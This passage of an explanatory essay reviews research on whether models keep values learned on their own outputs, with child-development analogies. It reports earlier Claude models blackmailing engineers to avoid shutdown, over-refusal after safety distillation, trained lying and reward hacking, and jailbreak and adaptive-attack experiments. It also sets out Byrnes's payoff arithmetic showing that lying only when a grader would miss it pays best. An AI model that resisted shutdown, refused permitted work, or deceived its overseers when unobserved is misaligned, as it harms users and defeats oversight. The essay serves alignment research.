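RL can't reward a response that never turns up, so late on-policy training may not install a value at all if the model hardly ever expresses it. On-policy distillation can have a similar problem, because in its simplest form the teacher scores only the tokens that the student chose. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, therefore gives SFT the role of introducing patterns that the learner would not reliably produce alone.

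### Keeping earlier values

Dubiński and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of own and borrowed data. They tested whether a model trained to lie about trivia, under an inoculation prompt that asks for the lies, stays well behaved otherwise. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each answered the same 6,000 trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They then used SFT to train each model on either its own lies or the other model's, with the inoculation prompt in place, so only the source of the lies differed.

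Supervised fine-tuning on all of a model's own answers would hardly change it, so Dubiński and colleagues kept only the answers in which no word began with "a".

They then asked open-ended questions unrelated to trivia. With the training prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers when the prompt only resembled the training prompt or asked for right answers instead.

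This supports the prediction about retention, but the effect isn't reliable. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with a longer prompt, training on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot but Qwen3-32B very little. They also trained these two models on data at five distances from what the models would have written. The less probable the training answers were under a model, the more misaligned it became. As with skills, the data's closeness to the model's own outputs seems to matter more than its source.

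Training on another model's data can also do less damage if the data includes reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on Qwen's lies. The rate fell to 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned before answering but its reasoning was left out of the training data, and to 3.1% when the reasoning was included. Qwen may have stated in its reasoning that the user wanted a wrong answer, which would give the lie an innocent explanation.

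Bad values can survive on-policy training too. Dubiński and colleagues note that when RL from human ratings failed to remove all the misalignment from Anthropic's reward-hacking models, up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. This fits the prediction but doesn't really test it, because there was no comparison with SFT.

A second set of experiments goes against the prediction. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They made teachers misaligned by training them on, for example, bad medical advice. The students started from the same well-behaved model as the teachers and learned from them on harmless prompts.

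Askin and colleagues compared SFT with two kinds of distillation from a misaligned teacher, using the same prompts and number of training steps for all three. In SFT, the student trained on the teacher's responses after a filter had removed the misaligned ones. Off-policy distillation used the same kind of responses, but the student learned to match all the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. For on-policy distillation, they used the simplest form, in which the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose.

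Before this training, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for its teachers. The rate rose to 57.6% after SFT, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 71.5% after off-policy distillation. So the students that practiced on their own responses gave misaligned answers more often than those that copied the teacher's text through SFT, but less often than those trained with off-policy distillation.

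Askin and colleagues tested whether the on-policy students had become misaligned simply by reinforcing their own occasional bad answers. They repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and removed its misaligned responses before each update, but the student became just as misaligned. A teacher's small corrections to harmless text were apparently enough to change how the student behaved elsewhere.

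All three methods use an imitation signal, so an evaluative signal can't explain the difference, though the methods also differ in how much of the teacher's probabilities the student sees. Training on its own responses keeps a model close to its old behavior only if the signal does little to push it away, and a misaligned teacher pushes it away at every token. Similarly, a girl could choose all her own moves in play and still become a bully if a bully corrected each one. Good teachers are just as influential. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought them nearly back to normal.

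### When a careful teacher makes a model less helpful

A teacher meant to improve a model's values can still damage an earlier one. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a model safer without making it less helpful. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text. They used on-policy self-distillation and put a safety constitution (a written set of principles) in the teacher's prompt only.

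For the first two columns below, a judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, so 50 means no change. The last column, from a different test, gives the share of safe requests the model complied with.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | Complied with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.0% |
| SFT | 59.6 | 56.5 | 95.5% |
| RL | 63.8 | 50.7 | 51.8% |
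| On-policy distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 96.6% |
| On-policy distillation from a teacher that first had SFT | 77.8 | 81.3 | 94.8% |

On-policy distillation made the model safer but halved its helpfulness score. The distilled model mostly still complied with harmless requests, but its answers became shorter and more formulaic, and it sometimes refused unnecessarily. When asked about circus elephant training, the original model explained the methods and why people object to them, while the distilled model's answer began with a refusal.

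The problem started with the teacher, which was the original model with the constitution in its prompt. The prompt made its answers short and cautious. Reverse KL then exaggerated this by discouraging long explanations, which the teacher rarely wrote. Adding some forward KL brought helpfulness back up to 45.9, but the safety score was then only 50.8, about where it had started.

Wen and colleagues fixed this with imitation. Before distillation, they gave the teacher some SFT with the constitution in its prompt. The training data mixed the original model's ordinary answers with safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model rewrote in its own style. The student of this new teacher was much safer and more helpful than the original model. Without the original model's ordinary answers in the training data, the student was about as safe, but its score on MathVista, a test of math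 problems with pictures, fell from 72.7 to 64.6.

The work on skills also showed the need for a close teacher. But other results here are less favorable to on-policy training. RL lowered the main model's MathVista score from 74.8 to 57.3, while SFT lowered it only to 69.4. The gap was two points or less for the other two models Wen and colleagues tested, but RL didn't do better than SFT on either. RL also made the main model refuse nearly half of the safe requests, even though the reward took helpfulness into account.

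RL and on-policy distillation both used the model's own responses here, so the large difference in helpfulness between them must come from the training signal. The comparison with SFT is less informative because SFT differs from both methods in the source of the responses and in the signal.

### Do values learned by imitation survive RL?

Developers often teach a model values by SFT and then use RL for everything else, so they need to know whether the RL erases those values. Anthropic tested this as part of a project described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). The project began with earlier Claude models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

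According to the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic trained several versions of a small Claude model on different data and then gave each one RL aimed at harmlessness. Before the RL, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on high-quality transcripts, both forms of imitation, had improved the model. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead on three measures throughout the RL.

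This fits the prediction that on-policy training changes earlier values little, and it also suggests that a value doesn't have to come from the model's own actions to last. But it was an easy test, because the RL rewarded harmlessness, which the earlier training had also encouraged. RL that rewarded blackmail would have been a harder test.

### Carrying a value over to new situations

In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), at the AI company Baseten, ran a small experiment on transfer to try to separate the effect of training on the model's own responses from the effect of the type of training signal. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts about violence and privacy, using a shortened version of Claude's constitution that the model's teacher or judge saw but the model did not. They then tested the model on 50 nonsensical questions. One assumed that developers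 would soon accept 100% of an AI's code suggestions because they were accepting more every quarter, and asked how to reorganize code review for that day.

A model that has learned to be honest should point out the mistake, even though nothing in its training resembled this question. Only on-policy self-distillation made the model better at this. It didn't improve after off-policy distillation from the same teacher, RL that scored its own responses against the constitution, or SFT on answers it had revised with the help of feedback. The model trained with on-policy self-distillation still answered sensible versions of the questions, so it hadn't just learned to object to everything.

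If this result is right, training requires both the model's own responses and detailed corrections. But Baseten sells services for running and training models, and the test was short and used only one small student model. Following the constitution also takes much more than spotting bad questions, and Kirkby and O'Neill say they can't tell whether the model learned a principle.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better evidence in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Their method is also a form of on-policy self-distillation, but it uses pairs of prompts, one of which makes good behavior easier. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the easier prompt, and the student responds to the harder one. For comparison, the researchers trained other students with SFT on responses the teacher wrote in advance to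 the easier prompts.

In the transfer test, the easier prompt contained a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. The harder prompt just asked for a toddler's snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes. The test used 104 such facts, and the three student models were trained on some subjects, such as one area of health, and tested on others. Two of the models did better after on-policy training than after SFT, and the third did about equally well after either.

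On-policy training again made models too cautious. In the tomato example, the teacher was instructed to answer the question as well as give the warning, but the student declined to give a recipe. One of the models, Llama, also handled harmless questions less well, with its score falling from 0.89 to 0.81.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with RL for making reasoning models refuse harmful requests, using the same prompts for both. In SFT, the student model learned from responses by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, while in RL it learned from its own responses, scored by a reward model. Higher scores in the table are better, and the safety tests run from 0 to 1.

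| Model and training | Safety (AttaQ) | Safety (AIR-Bench) | Science | Competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| After SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| After RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| After SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| After RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

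RL did better on every safety test, but SFT had already produced most of the improvement in the DeepSeek-distilled model. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model could also raise its score by becoming overcautious. RL changed both whose responses the model learned from and the type of signal, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

SFT's results depended heavily on whose responses the model copied. The DeepSeek-distilled model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's safe responses raised its AttaQ score by 0.39. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite model, which works differently, by only 0.02, though Granite was safer to begin with. Another dataset lowered Qwen's score from 0.73 to 0.49. As in the experiments on forgetting, training on another model's responses works better when they resemble what the model being trained would have written.

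Training a model on its own outputs may change how much of a value carries over to other tasks without changing which tasks it carries over to. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, misalignment spread more easily from medical advice to financial advice than to medical summaries. This was true whether the student model was trained on the teacher's text or on its own.

### Demonstrations and explanations

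The content of the training can matter more than whether the responses are the model's own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the project on blackmail, reports that training on scenarios very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's performance on a separate alignment test. Demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough, and the best results came from also teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

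Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, reports that Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15% by training on good responses, and to 3% by training on versions of the same responses that also included ethical deliberation. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas produced gains as large as those from 85 million tokens of blackmail-like scenarios.

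In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model helps the user think it through, so the model never practices resisting temptation itself. *Teaching Claude why* says that Anthropic used supervised learning for this data. What the model learned by imitating advice to other people therefore carried over to its own conduct, which is a bigger jump than most of the on-policy experiments tested.

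These results are a problem for the thesis. They suggest that SFT transferred poorly in other experiments partly because the demonstrations showed what to do without showing why. Hoffman made a similar claim about how parents discipline their children. But the results don't show that explanations would beat on-policy training, because the published comparison is between different demonstrations, not between demonstrations and RL.

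The documents a model is trained on beforehand also affect what it learns from demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a description of how a model should behave, before giving them demonstrations. Two models given the same demonstrations could end up with different values if their documents described different specs. Neither stage of training involved learning from the model's own actions.

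The models may have learned from the documents how to interpret the demonstrations. If a girl sees her brother give back a truck, she might conclude that he is kind or that he is afraid of their father, and what she has heard about him will affect which she believes. But this approach doesn't always work, since Jose and Stastny's documents failed to get models to interpret reward hacking as harmless.

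### Holding out against pressure

Han and colleagues also used their method to train models to resist pressure. In one experiment, the teacher received an ordinary multiple-choice question and the student received the same question with a false hint. For example, a question about the effects of inflation might include "THE ANSWER IS C" when the right answer was D. The student practiced answering the version with the hint, and the teacher corrected its responses.

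Before training, the three models chose the answer in the hint 15.4% of the time on average. This average fell to 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The models would have answered some of these questions wrong without a hint, so Han and colleagues also measured how much the hint increased the rate. On-policy training reduced this increase by 76% to 85%, depending on the model, and SFT reduced it by 36% to 72%.

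They also tested jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The teacher received the plain request, which it normally refused, and the student received the same request disguised as, for example, a film scene. After training on 100 such requests, both kinds of student resisted nearly all the ready-made jailbreaks in the test. About a third of those jailbreaks had worked on the untrained models.

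In a harder test, Han and colleagues used RL to train an attacker against each defended model, so the attacker also learned from its own successes and failures. Attacks succeeded against the untrained models 97% of the time. Against two Qwen models, they succeeded 12% and 4% of the time after SFT, and 0% and 1% after on-policy training. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted about equally well after either method, but SFT made it refuse many more harmless requests.

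The paper gives three conflicting figures for SFT's overall result. According to the abstract, SFT resisted 87% of the adaptive attacks, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded in 87% of cases. In the results section, the attacker's average success rate is about 5%. The results for individual models fit the 5% figure, which would make on-policy training's advantage real but fairly small.

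On-policy training also preserved other skills better, at least for gpt-oss-20b. After SFT against jailbreaks, that model scored below 10% on tests of science, math and following instructions, but it kept much more of its ability after on-policy training. SFT against false hints lowered its scores on the same tests by 15 to 35 points, compared with about 7 points at most for on-policy training.

Both kinds of student learned from the same teacher without any reward, so reward didn't cause the difference. But SFT trained students on the teacher's chosen words, while on-policy training used reverse KL, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of training on the student's own responses. Han and colleagues also didn't include RL.

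The original model wrote the SFT responses, so they were already close to what the student would have written without the pressure. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason that similarity isn't enough. It argues that a model mostly needs correcting at the points in its own response where it starts to go wrong, whereas SFT trains it to imitate every part of a fixed answer. In the paper's experiments, even SFT on a model's own safe responses left the model far from its safety teacher.

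These are the most encouraging results for the idea that on-policy training makes values hold up better under pressure. However, Han and colleagues' students practiced under the same general kinds of pressure they later faced. The results suggest that a girl who practices refusing dares will get better at it than one who memorizes somebody else's refusals, but they don't show that a girl who learned not to grab trucks by grabbing one would be any better at refusing a dare. A single false hint is also much milder pressure than an hour of argument.

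### Values the model rarely expresses

None of these experiments tested whether on-policy training alone can instill a value that a model almost never expresses, but several bear on the question. Han and colleagues point out that their method needs a prompt that already makes the teacher behave well, because the method can only pass on what the teacher does. Wen and colleagues needed supervised fine-tuning before their on-policy training worked properly.

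*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains a model on a constitution in a similar order. The model first learns from synthetic documents about the constitution's rules, and then from example answers that follow them. After that, it goes through 60 steps of RL, in which a Claude model judges whether its answers comply. By the time RL starts, the model should be producing enough good answers for RL to reinforce.

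The corollary also applies to bad behavior, as Wang and colleagues' results with o3-mini suggested. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that some chat models with about 7 billion parameters learned little or no harmful exploitation from RL in an environment that allowed it, while base models of the same size, which lacked safety training, learned a lot. Safety training had apparently made harmful responses so rare that RL seldom rewarded them. But this protection depends on the environment, and in some environments safety training had the opposite effect.

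### The predictions and the results

| Prediction | Results | Did the studies separate own responses from type of signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Retention: later on-policy training disturbs earlier values less, whether they are good or bad. | Mixed. Own data roughly halved GPT-4.1's misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues, but hardly helped Qwen3-32B. On-policy students lost more of their good values than SFT students in Askin and colleagues, and on-policy distillation halved helpfulness in Wen and colleagues. | Yes in Dubiński and colleagues. Mostly in Askin and colleagues, where every signal was imitation. Not between SFT and the other methods in Wen and colleagues. |
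| Transfer: a value practiced on the model's own responses carries over better than copied phrasing. | Some support. On-policy training did better for two of three models in Han and colleagues, and RL did modestly better than SFT in Jia and colleagues. Only on-policy self-distillation helped in Kirkby and O'Neill. But SFT with explanations also transferred well at Anthropic. | Mostly in Han and colleagues and in Kirkby and O'Neill's comparison of two kinds of distillation. No in Jia and colleagues. |
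| Resistance: no clear prediction. | On-policy training did better against false hints and adaptive jailbreaks in Han and colleagues, after practice under similar pressure. | Mostly. The teacher was the same, but the way of matching it differed. |
| Corollary: late on-policy training may fail to install a value that the model almost never expresses. | No direct test. Safety training made harmful behavior harder for RL to reinforce in one environment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, which fits the same reasoning. | No. The models differed in their earlier training, and all of them had RL. |

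## How far does the comparison between a child and a trained model hold?

Most of the boys who resisted playing with a toy robot under a mild threat still left it alone six weeks later. How far this result applies to language models depends on how similarly children and models learn. They differ in whether they act or imitate first, where their rewards come from, whether they ever stop learning, and how much they learn from a single act.

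### Acting first or imitating first

A baby acts before she can copy anyone. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that infants' first sounds don't resemble the speech around them, and that children with hearing loss make such sounds too. A language model instead starts by imitating human text, and the policy it learns this way produces the actions it later learns from. The girl who grabs a truck may have no idea what will happen, whereas a model has already read many stories in which one child takes a toy and another cries.

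Babies also learn a lot by watching and listening. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces. Over the same period they get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing foreign ones. They learn this without being rewarded, and Dupoux and colleagues compare it to training a language model to predict text, so pretraining has a rough counterpart in infancy.

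But a baby's predictions don't automatically become behavior. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that pretraining turns observations directly into actions. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself. When a baby hears a word, her brain gets better at predicting sounds, but to say the word it has to send commands to her mouth. A pretrained model needs no motive to imitate, but Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, as a result of what they have found rewarding. For example, someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person she admires does it, and less likely if a person she despises does.

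Byrnes thinks today's chat models are mostly decent because they inherited their habits from the people who wrote their training text. If he is right, their good values came from imitation, and the main advantage of on-policy training is that it tends not to change those values. That would reverse part of the thesis about robust values.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) takes a more pessimistic view of pretraining. Minai compares correcting a pretrained model to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, but thinks the model is harder to correct because it already knows so much. He expects harmful tendencies to remain hidden beneath superficially good behavior. Both views could be right, since people write cruel things as well as kind ones. The toxic persona that researchers found inside GPT-4o probably came from pretraining too.

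The difference in order weakens any argument that a model could acquire a value from scratch because a child did. The model was already trained on human-written text that expresses both the value and its opposite. But this difference doesn't affect the experiments on forgetting, because they started with pretrained models.

### Where the reward comes from

Byrnes thinks that innate drives make the girl mind her friend's tears, and that these drives matter more than whether she learned by acting or by copying. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience during an animal's life, and a steering subsystem. The innate rewards he lists include food when hungry, pain (which counts against an action) and various social feelings.

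Suppose a boy sees Ahmed standing in line for ice cream. He learns that the line leads to ice cream, but this gives him a reason to join only if he already likes ice cream. Byrnes argues that a person without social drives would learn only facts like this from watching people, including facts about what they feel. He estimates that over 95% of people do have social drives, such as an innate wish to fit in. For them, seeing Ahmed wait his turn makes waiting seem like the right thing to do.

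An RL agent has only the reward its developers give it. Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant could raise its reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Letting an unhappy user correct the reward might not help, because a sufficiently capable agent could pressure her into saying she was happy.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes separates rewards by what they depend on. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on things an outsider could observe, such as the agent's actions and their results. Almost all rewards in RL are behaviorist, including those for language models, which assign a number to a response. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity rewards are one example, and Byrnes believes that people's moral and social drives are others.

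The distinction matters because a behaviorist reward can't punish a lie that nobody notices. Suppose a model scores 0 for an honest report, 1 for a lie that the grader misses and −5 for a lie that it catches, and that the grader catches 90% of lies. The average scores are

> never lie: 0
> always lie: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4
> lie only when the grader would miss it: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The careful liar does best, and raising the penalty to 500 makes no difference to it because it never incurs the penalty. A real model would sometimes misjudge its chances of being caught. With a penalty of 5, lying when it seems safe loses more than it gains once the grader catches more than one in six of those lies. So heavy penalties and unpredictable checks can work on a model that is bad at guessing when someone is checking, but Byrnes expects capable agents to become good at guessing. The numbers here are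 invented.

His own example is a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot leaves the prison unguarded and the front door open, he will still walk out. Punishment taught him which attempts fail, but it didn't make him want to stay.

The severely threatened boys in Freedman's experiment behaved much like this prisoner, but most of the mildly threatened boys didn't, so children can evidently learn more than how to avoid trouble. In Byrnes's terms, the mildly threatened boys may have come to find the thought of playing with the robot unpleasant in itself.

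Byrnes explains compassion in a similar way in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He describes a button that would destroy a distant planet full of happy aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea, without anyone ever finding out. He would refuse to press it because thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel as bad to him as stubbing his toe. An agent with a behaviorist reward would have no such reason to refuse.

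Byrnes suggests an explanation for why a person doesn't gradually lose her compassion by getting away with small unkind acts. In his account, the brain has built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch, and uses them to train another system that recognizes people in her thoughts. This system learns only when someone is present. When she is alone, it keeps working but stops changing, so she doesn't unlearn compassion. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated child kept its good behavior for much the same reason. The network that predicted approval trained only while the caregiver was there.

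This is a theory about the brain, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the human reward function makes kindness rewarding. He also doesn't think rewarding thoughts is enough, since he expects curiosity to make an AI harder to align. His warning mainly concerns future agents that get nearly all their abilities from RL. He thinks today's models are safer because pretraining supplies most of their abilities and good habits, though he expects more RL to dilute those habits.

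Even so, the source of reward weakens the comparison more than any other difference. A child's kindness may depend on drives that a model trained on a grader's scores lacks, so it is weak evidence that practice and feedback would make a model kind. But Byrnes's argument is about which values a learner ends up with. Two models with the same grader could still differ in how well they keep a value, depending on whose responses they train on.

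### Whether learning ever stops

A child keeps learning whether or not anyone wants her to, while most language models stop when their developers release them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user's praise can affect the rest of a conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. One obstacle to further learning is that a model can forget what it learned earlier. Fixed weights also have an advantage. IBM AI architect Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust a model partly because it works the same way today as it did yesterday.

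Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution, but fixed weights were still the norm in late November. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a new paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. They tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. Downes thinks the paper could be a major turning point, but writes that models are normally trained and then frozen. The same month, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reported on a world model (a system that predicts what will happen next) that can adapt to unexpected conditions while it plans.

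A frozen model's values can't fade while people use it, so later learning can weaken them only when a developer trains the model again. A user can still talk the model into something within a conversation, but that depends on how well its values resist pressure. A frozen model also can't grow out of a bad lesson.

People's values may also be less permanent than the thesis suggests. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes cites how quickly Americans changed their minds about gay marriage as evidence that adults don't simply keep what they learned as children.

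Someone who never stops learning can protect her values by choosing her experiences. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. Similarly, a girl could stay away from friends who steal. As in the learning trap, avoiding an experience means she misses the feedback from it, but here that benefits her. A model in training usually has to respond to whatever prompts the developer picks. It could still avoid certain responses, but that would protect bad values as well as good ones.

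If future models learn continuously, they will face more of the problems that children face. Minai warns that such an agent could lose any good behavior its makers built in. Byrnes expects that open-ended learning would need some objective to keep it on track, and that this objective would slowly replace the decency a model got from human text. Others reply that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, and that a model might do the same, especially if developers kept training its character as it learned. The experiments on retention lasted only one or a few rounds of training, so we can't tell from them which side is right.

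### How much a single act reveals

When the girl takes the truck, she feels her friend pull back, hears him cry and finds that he won't play with her afterwards. Her mother may also say, "He's crying because he was still playing with it," which tells the girl which part of her behavior was wrong and why. In much of the RL used on language models, the only feedback is one number at the end of a response. If that number can only mean pass or fail, each attempt provides at most one bit of information. If the model passes 1% of the time, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average.

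Silver and Sutton want agents to have much richer experience, but their proposed reward function still combines all the signals into a single number. The agent could use the signals to improve its predictions, as Sutton would want, but better predictions wouldn't determine which outcomes it cares about.

A toddler with a new toy can also choose how to learn about it. She can try things at random, watch another child, listen to instructions, or imagine what she might do. Dupoux and colleagues point out that developers use a separate training method for each of these kinds of learning, in a fixed sequence they worked out by trial and error. They propose a system that switches between observation and action by itself. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, because it is hard to tell causes from coincidences just by watching, and learning only by acting can take a huge number of attempts.

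Developers can reduce this difference more easily than the others. On-policy distillation and the checking program in the card game already give a model more than a score, and Anthropic added reasons to its demonstrations. Richer feedback also gives a bad teacher more influence, as Askin and colleagues found with misaligned teachers. So findings about children who hear explanations are of little relevance to RL with a single score, but they may be more relevant to methods that give a model detailed corrections or reasons.

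### Does upbringing matter more than the kind of mind?

Some researchers think the comparison with children is useful despite these differences. Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, has defended the claim that people raise decent children because they understand children's inductive biases, meaning what a learner tends to infer from a given experience. If a boy scowls as he agrees to clean his room, his father can reward him with a snack and still predict that he won't clean it when nobody is there to reward him. The father knows roughly how boys generalize, so he doesn't need to see inside his son's head or find a perfect reward.

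A critic replied that parents' deliberate efforts do little to explain why children share their values. Children get half of their genes from each parent, grow up in similar surroundings and copy adults who are paying them no attention. The critic guessed that if someone paid parents to make their children love playing the piano, perhaps 35% of the children would, compared with 3% otherwise. On this view, parents can instil a value deliberately, but most values would pass on without such effort. Turner accepted that deliberate parenting was probably not the main factor. He added that developers have an advantage over parents because developers also control a model's reward system.

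Developers control that system but don't understand its effects very well, whereas parents can draw on their own childhoods and on generations of other people's children. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, so their sense of how models generalize was clearly worse than the father's sense of his son. Turner's argument is a good reason to study what models infer from training, but not to assume that they infer what a child would.

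In *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), Scott Viteri argues that if developers could give a sufficiently capable AI the equivalent of a human childhood, its training would matter more than the fact that it runs on transistors and learns by gradient descent. He argues that capable minds tend to become alike because few kinds of mind work well. Separately trained image classifiers, for example, tend to develop the same detectors for curves. Viteri thinks values converge too, because they are built out of concepts. He expects that if octopuses ever invented language models, even they would have fairly human values by then, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale to build the computers.

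Byrnes objected in the comments that only certain kinds of learner can have a childhood at all. A rock doesn't have one, even in a loving family. A chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years, shares a child's home but not her upbringing. Children play with each other because they want to. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas a model trained only to predict what people say would say it in situations where other people are usually hungry. Children can even create a grammatical language that nobody around them speaks, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, so they must be doing more than predicting what they observe.

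Byrnes's most telling example is an AI that works exactly like a sociopath's brain and grows up in a kind family. Viteri agreed that it would become a sociopath. He then narrowed his claim: training matters more above some level of competence, because he thinks competition eventually favors agents that communicate and cooperate. Byrnes answered that cruel people can be highly competent. Even if Viteri is right, most of the pressure toward kindness would come after AI was powerful enough to destroy people.

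The two disagree partly about what counts as upbringing. Viteri counts the whole training procedure, which includes the model's reward, while a child is born with much of her reward already in place. Training clearly matters a great deal for current language models, since a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves. But a childlike upbringing wouldn't necessarily give a model childlike values unless it also provided something like a child's drives.

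Minai proposes copying more of human development. He wants developers to train an agent in stages of increasing complexity and teach it values at every stage, instead of adding them once it is capable. He compares this to a child who learns to avoid tantrums and becomes a more responsible adult, or a puppy whose owner house-trains it early. He would also build in innate traits that make an agent easier to align. He aims for "bounded alignment", meaning behavior that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all of the time.

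Minai gives no experimental evidence that staged training works better. Some results on language models fit his idea, such as Li and colleagues' finding that documents a model reads first can change what it learns from later demonstrations. Jose and Stastny also suspected that associations from pretraining are hard to break. But in both cases the model learned the early lessons from text, so this is better evidence for teaching values early than for teaching them through the model's own actions. Minai also concedes that even deeply learned values may fail under stress or bad influences, as they can in people.

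### What carries over to models

We cannot infer that a model will hold its values firmly if it learns them from consequences just because children do, and the thesis depends on this inference more than any other. Even if children do, consequences affect them through innate feelings, and most of their learning comes before they have read anything. A developer also cannot copy the mild threat by making a model's rewards smaller, because nobody has shown that a model needs to find its own reasons for behaving well, as the boys apparently did.

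Some more modest inferences hold despite all four differences. We can't tell from good behavior under supervision why a learner behaves well, whether the learner is a girl whose mother is watching or a model whose answers are being graded. Rich feedback can make the right motive more likely, but someone still has to test what the learner does when the possible motives lead to different actions. Practice can also teach a narrower lesson than the teacher intended, as it did for the infants who judged gaps well only when sitting and for the game-playing agent that ran past the coin.

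Learning only from their own actions also leaves gaps for both the child and the model, because neither gets feedback on what it never tries. Pretraining changes which responses the model never tries, but both can fill such gaps from another's example.

Finally, learners can draw different lessons from the same act with the same reward, depending on what the act means to them. This happened with children who expected a certificate for drawing and with models that had permission to exploit a flawed task. The causes may be quite different, but researchers have seen the effect separately in children and in models, so this inference doesn't depend on a shared cause.
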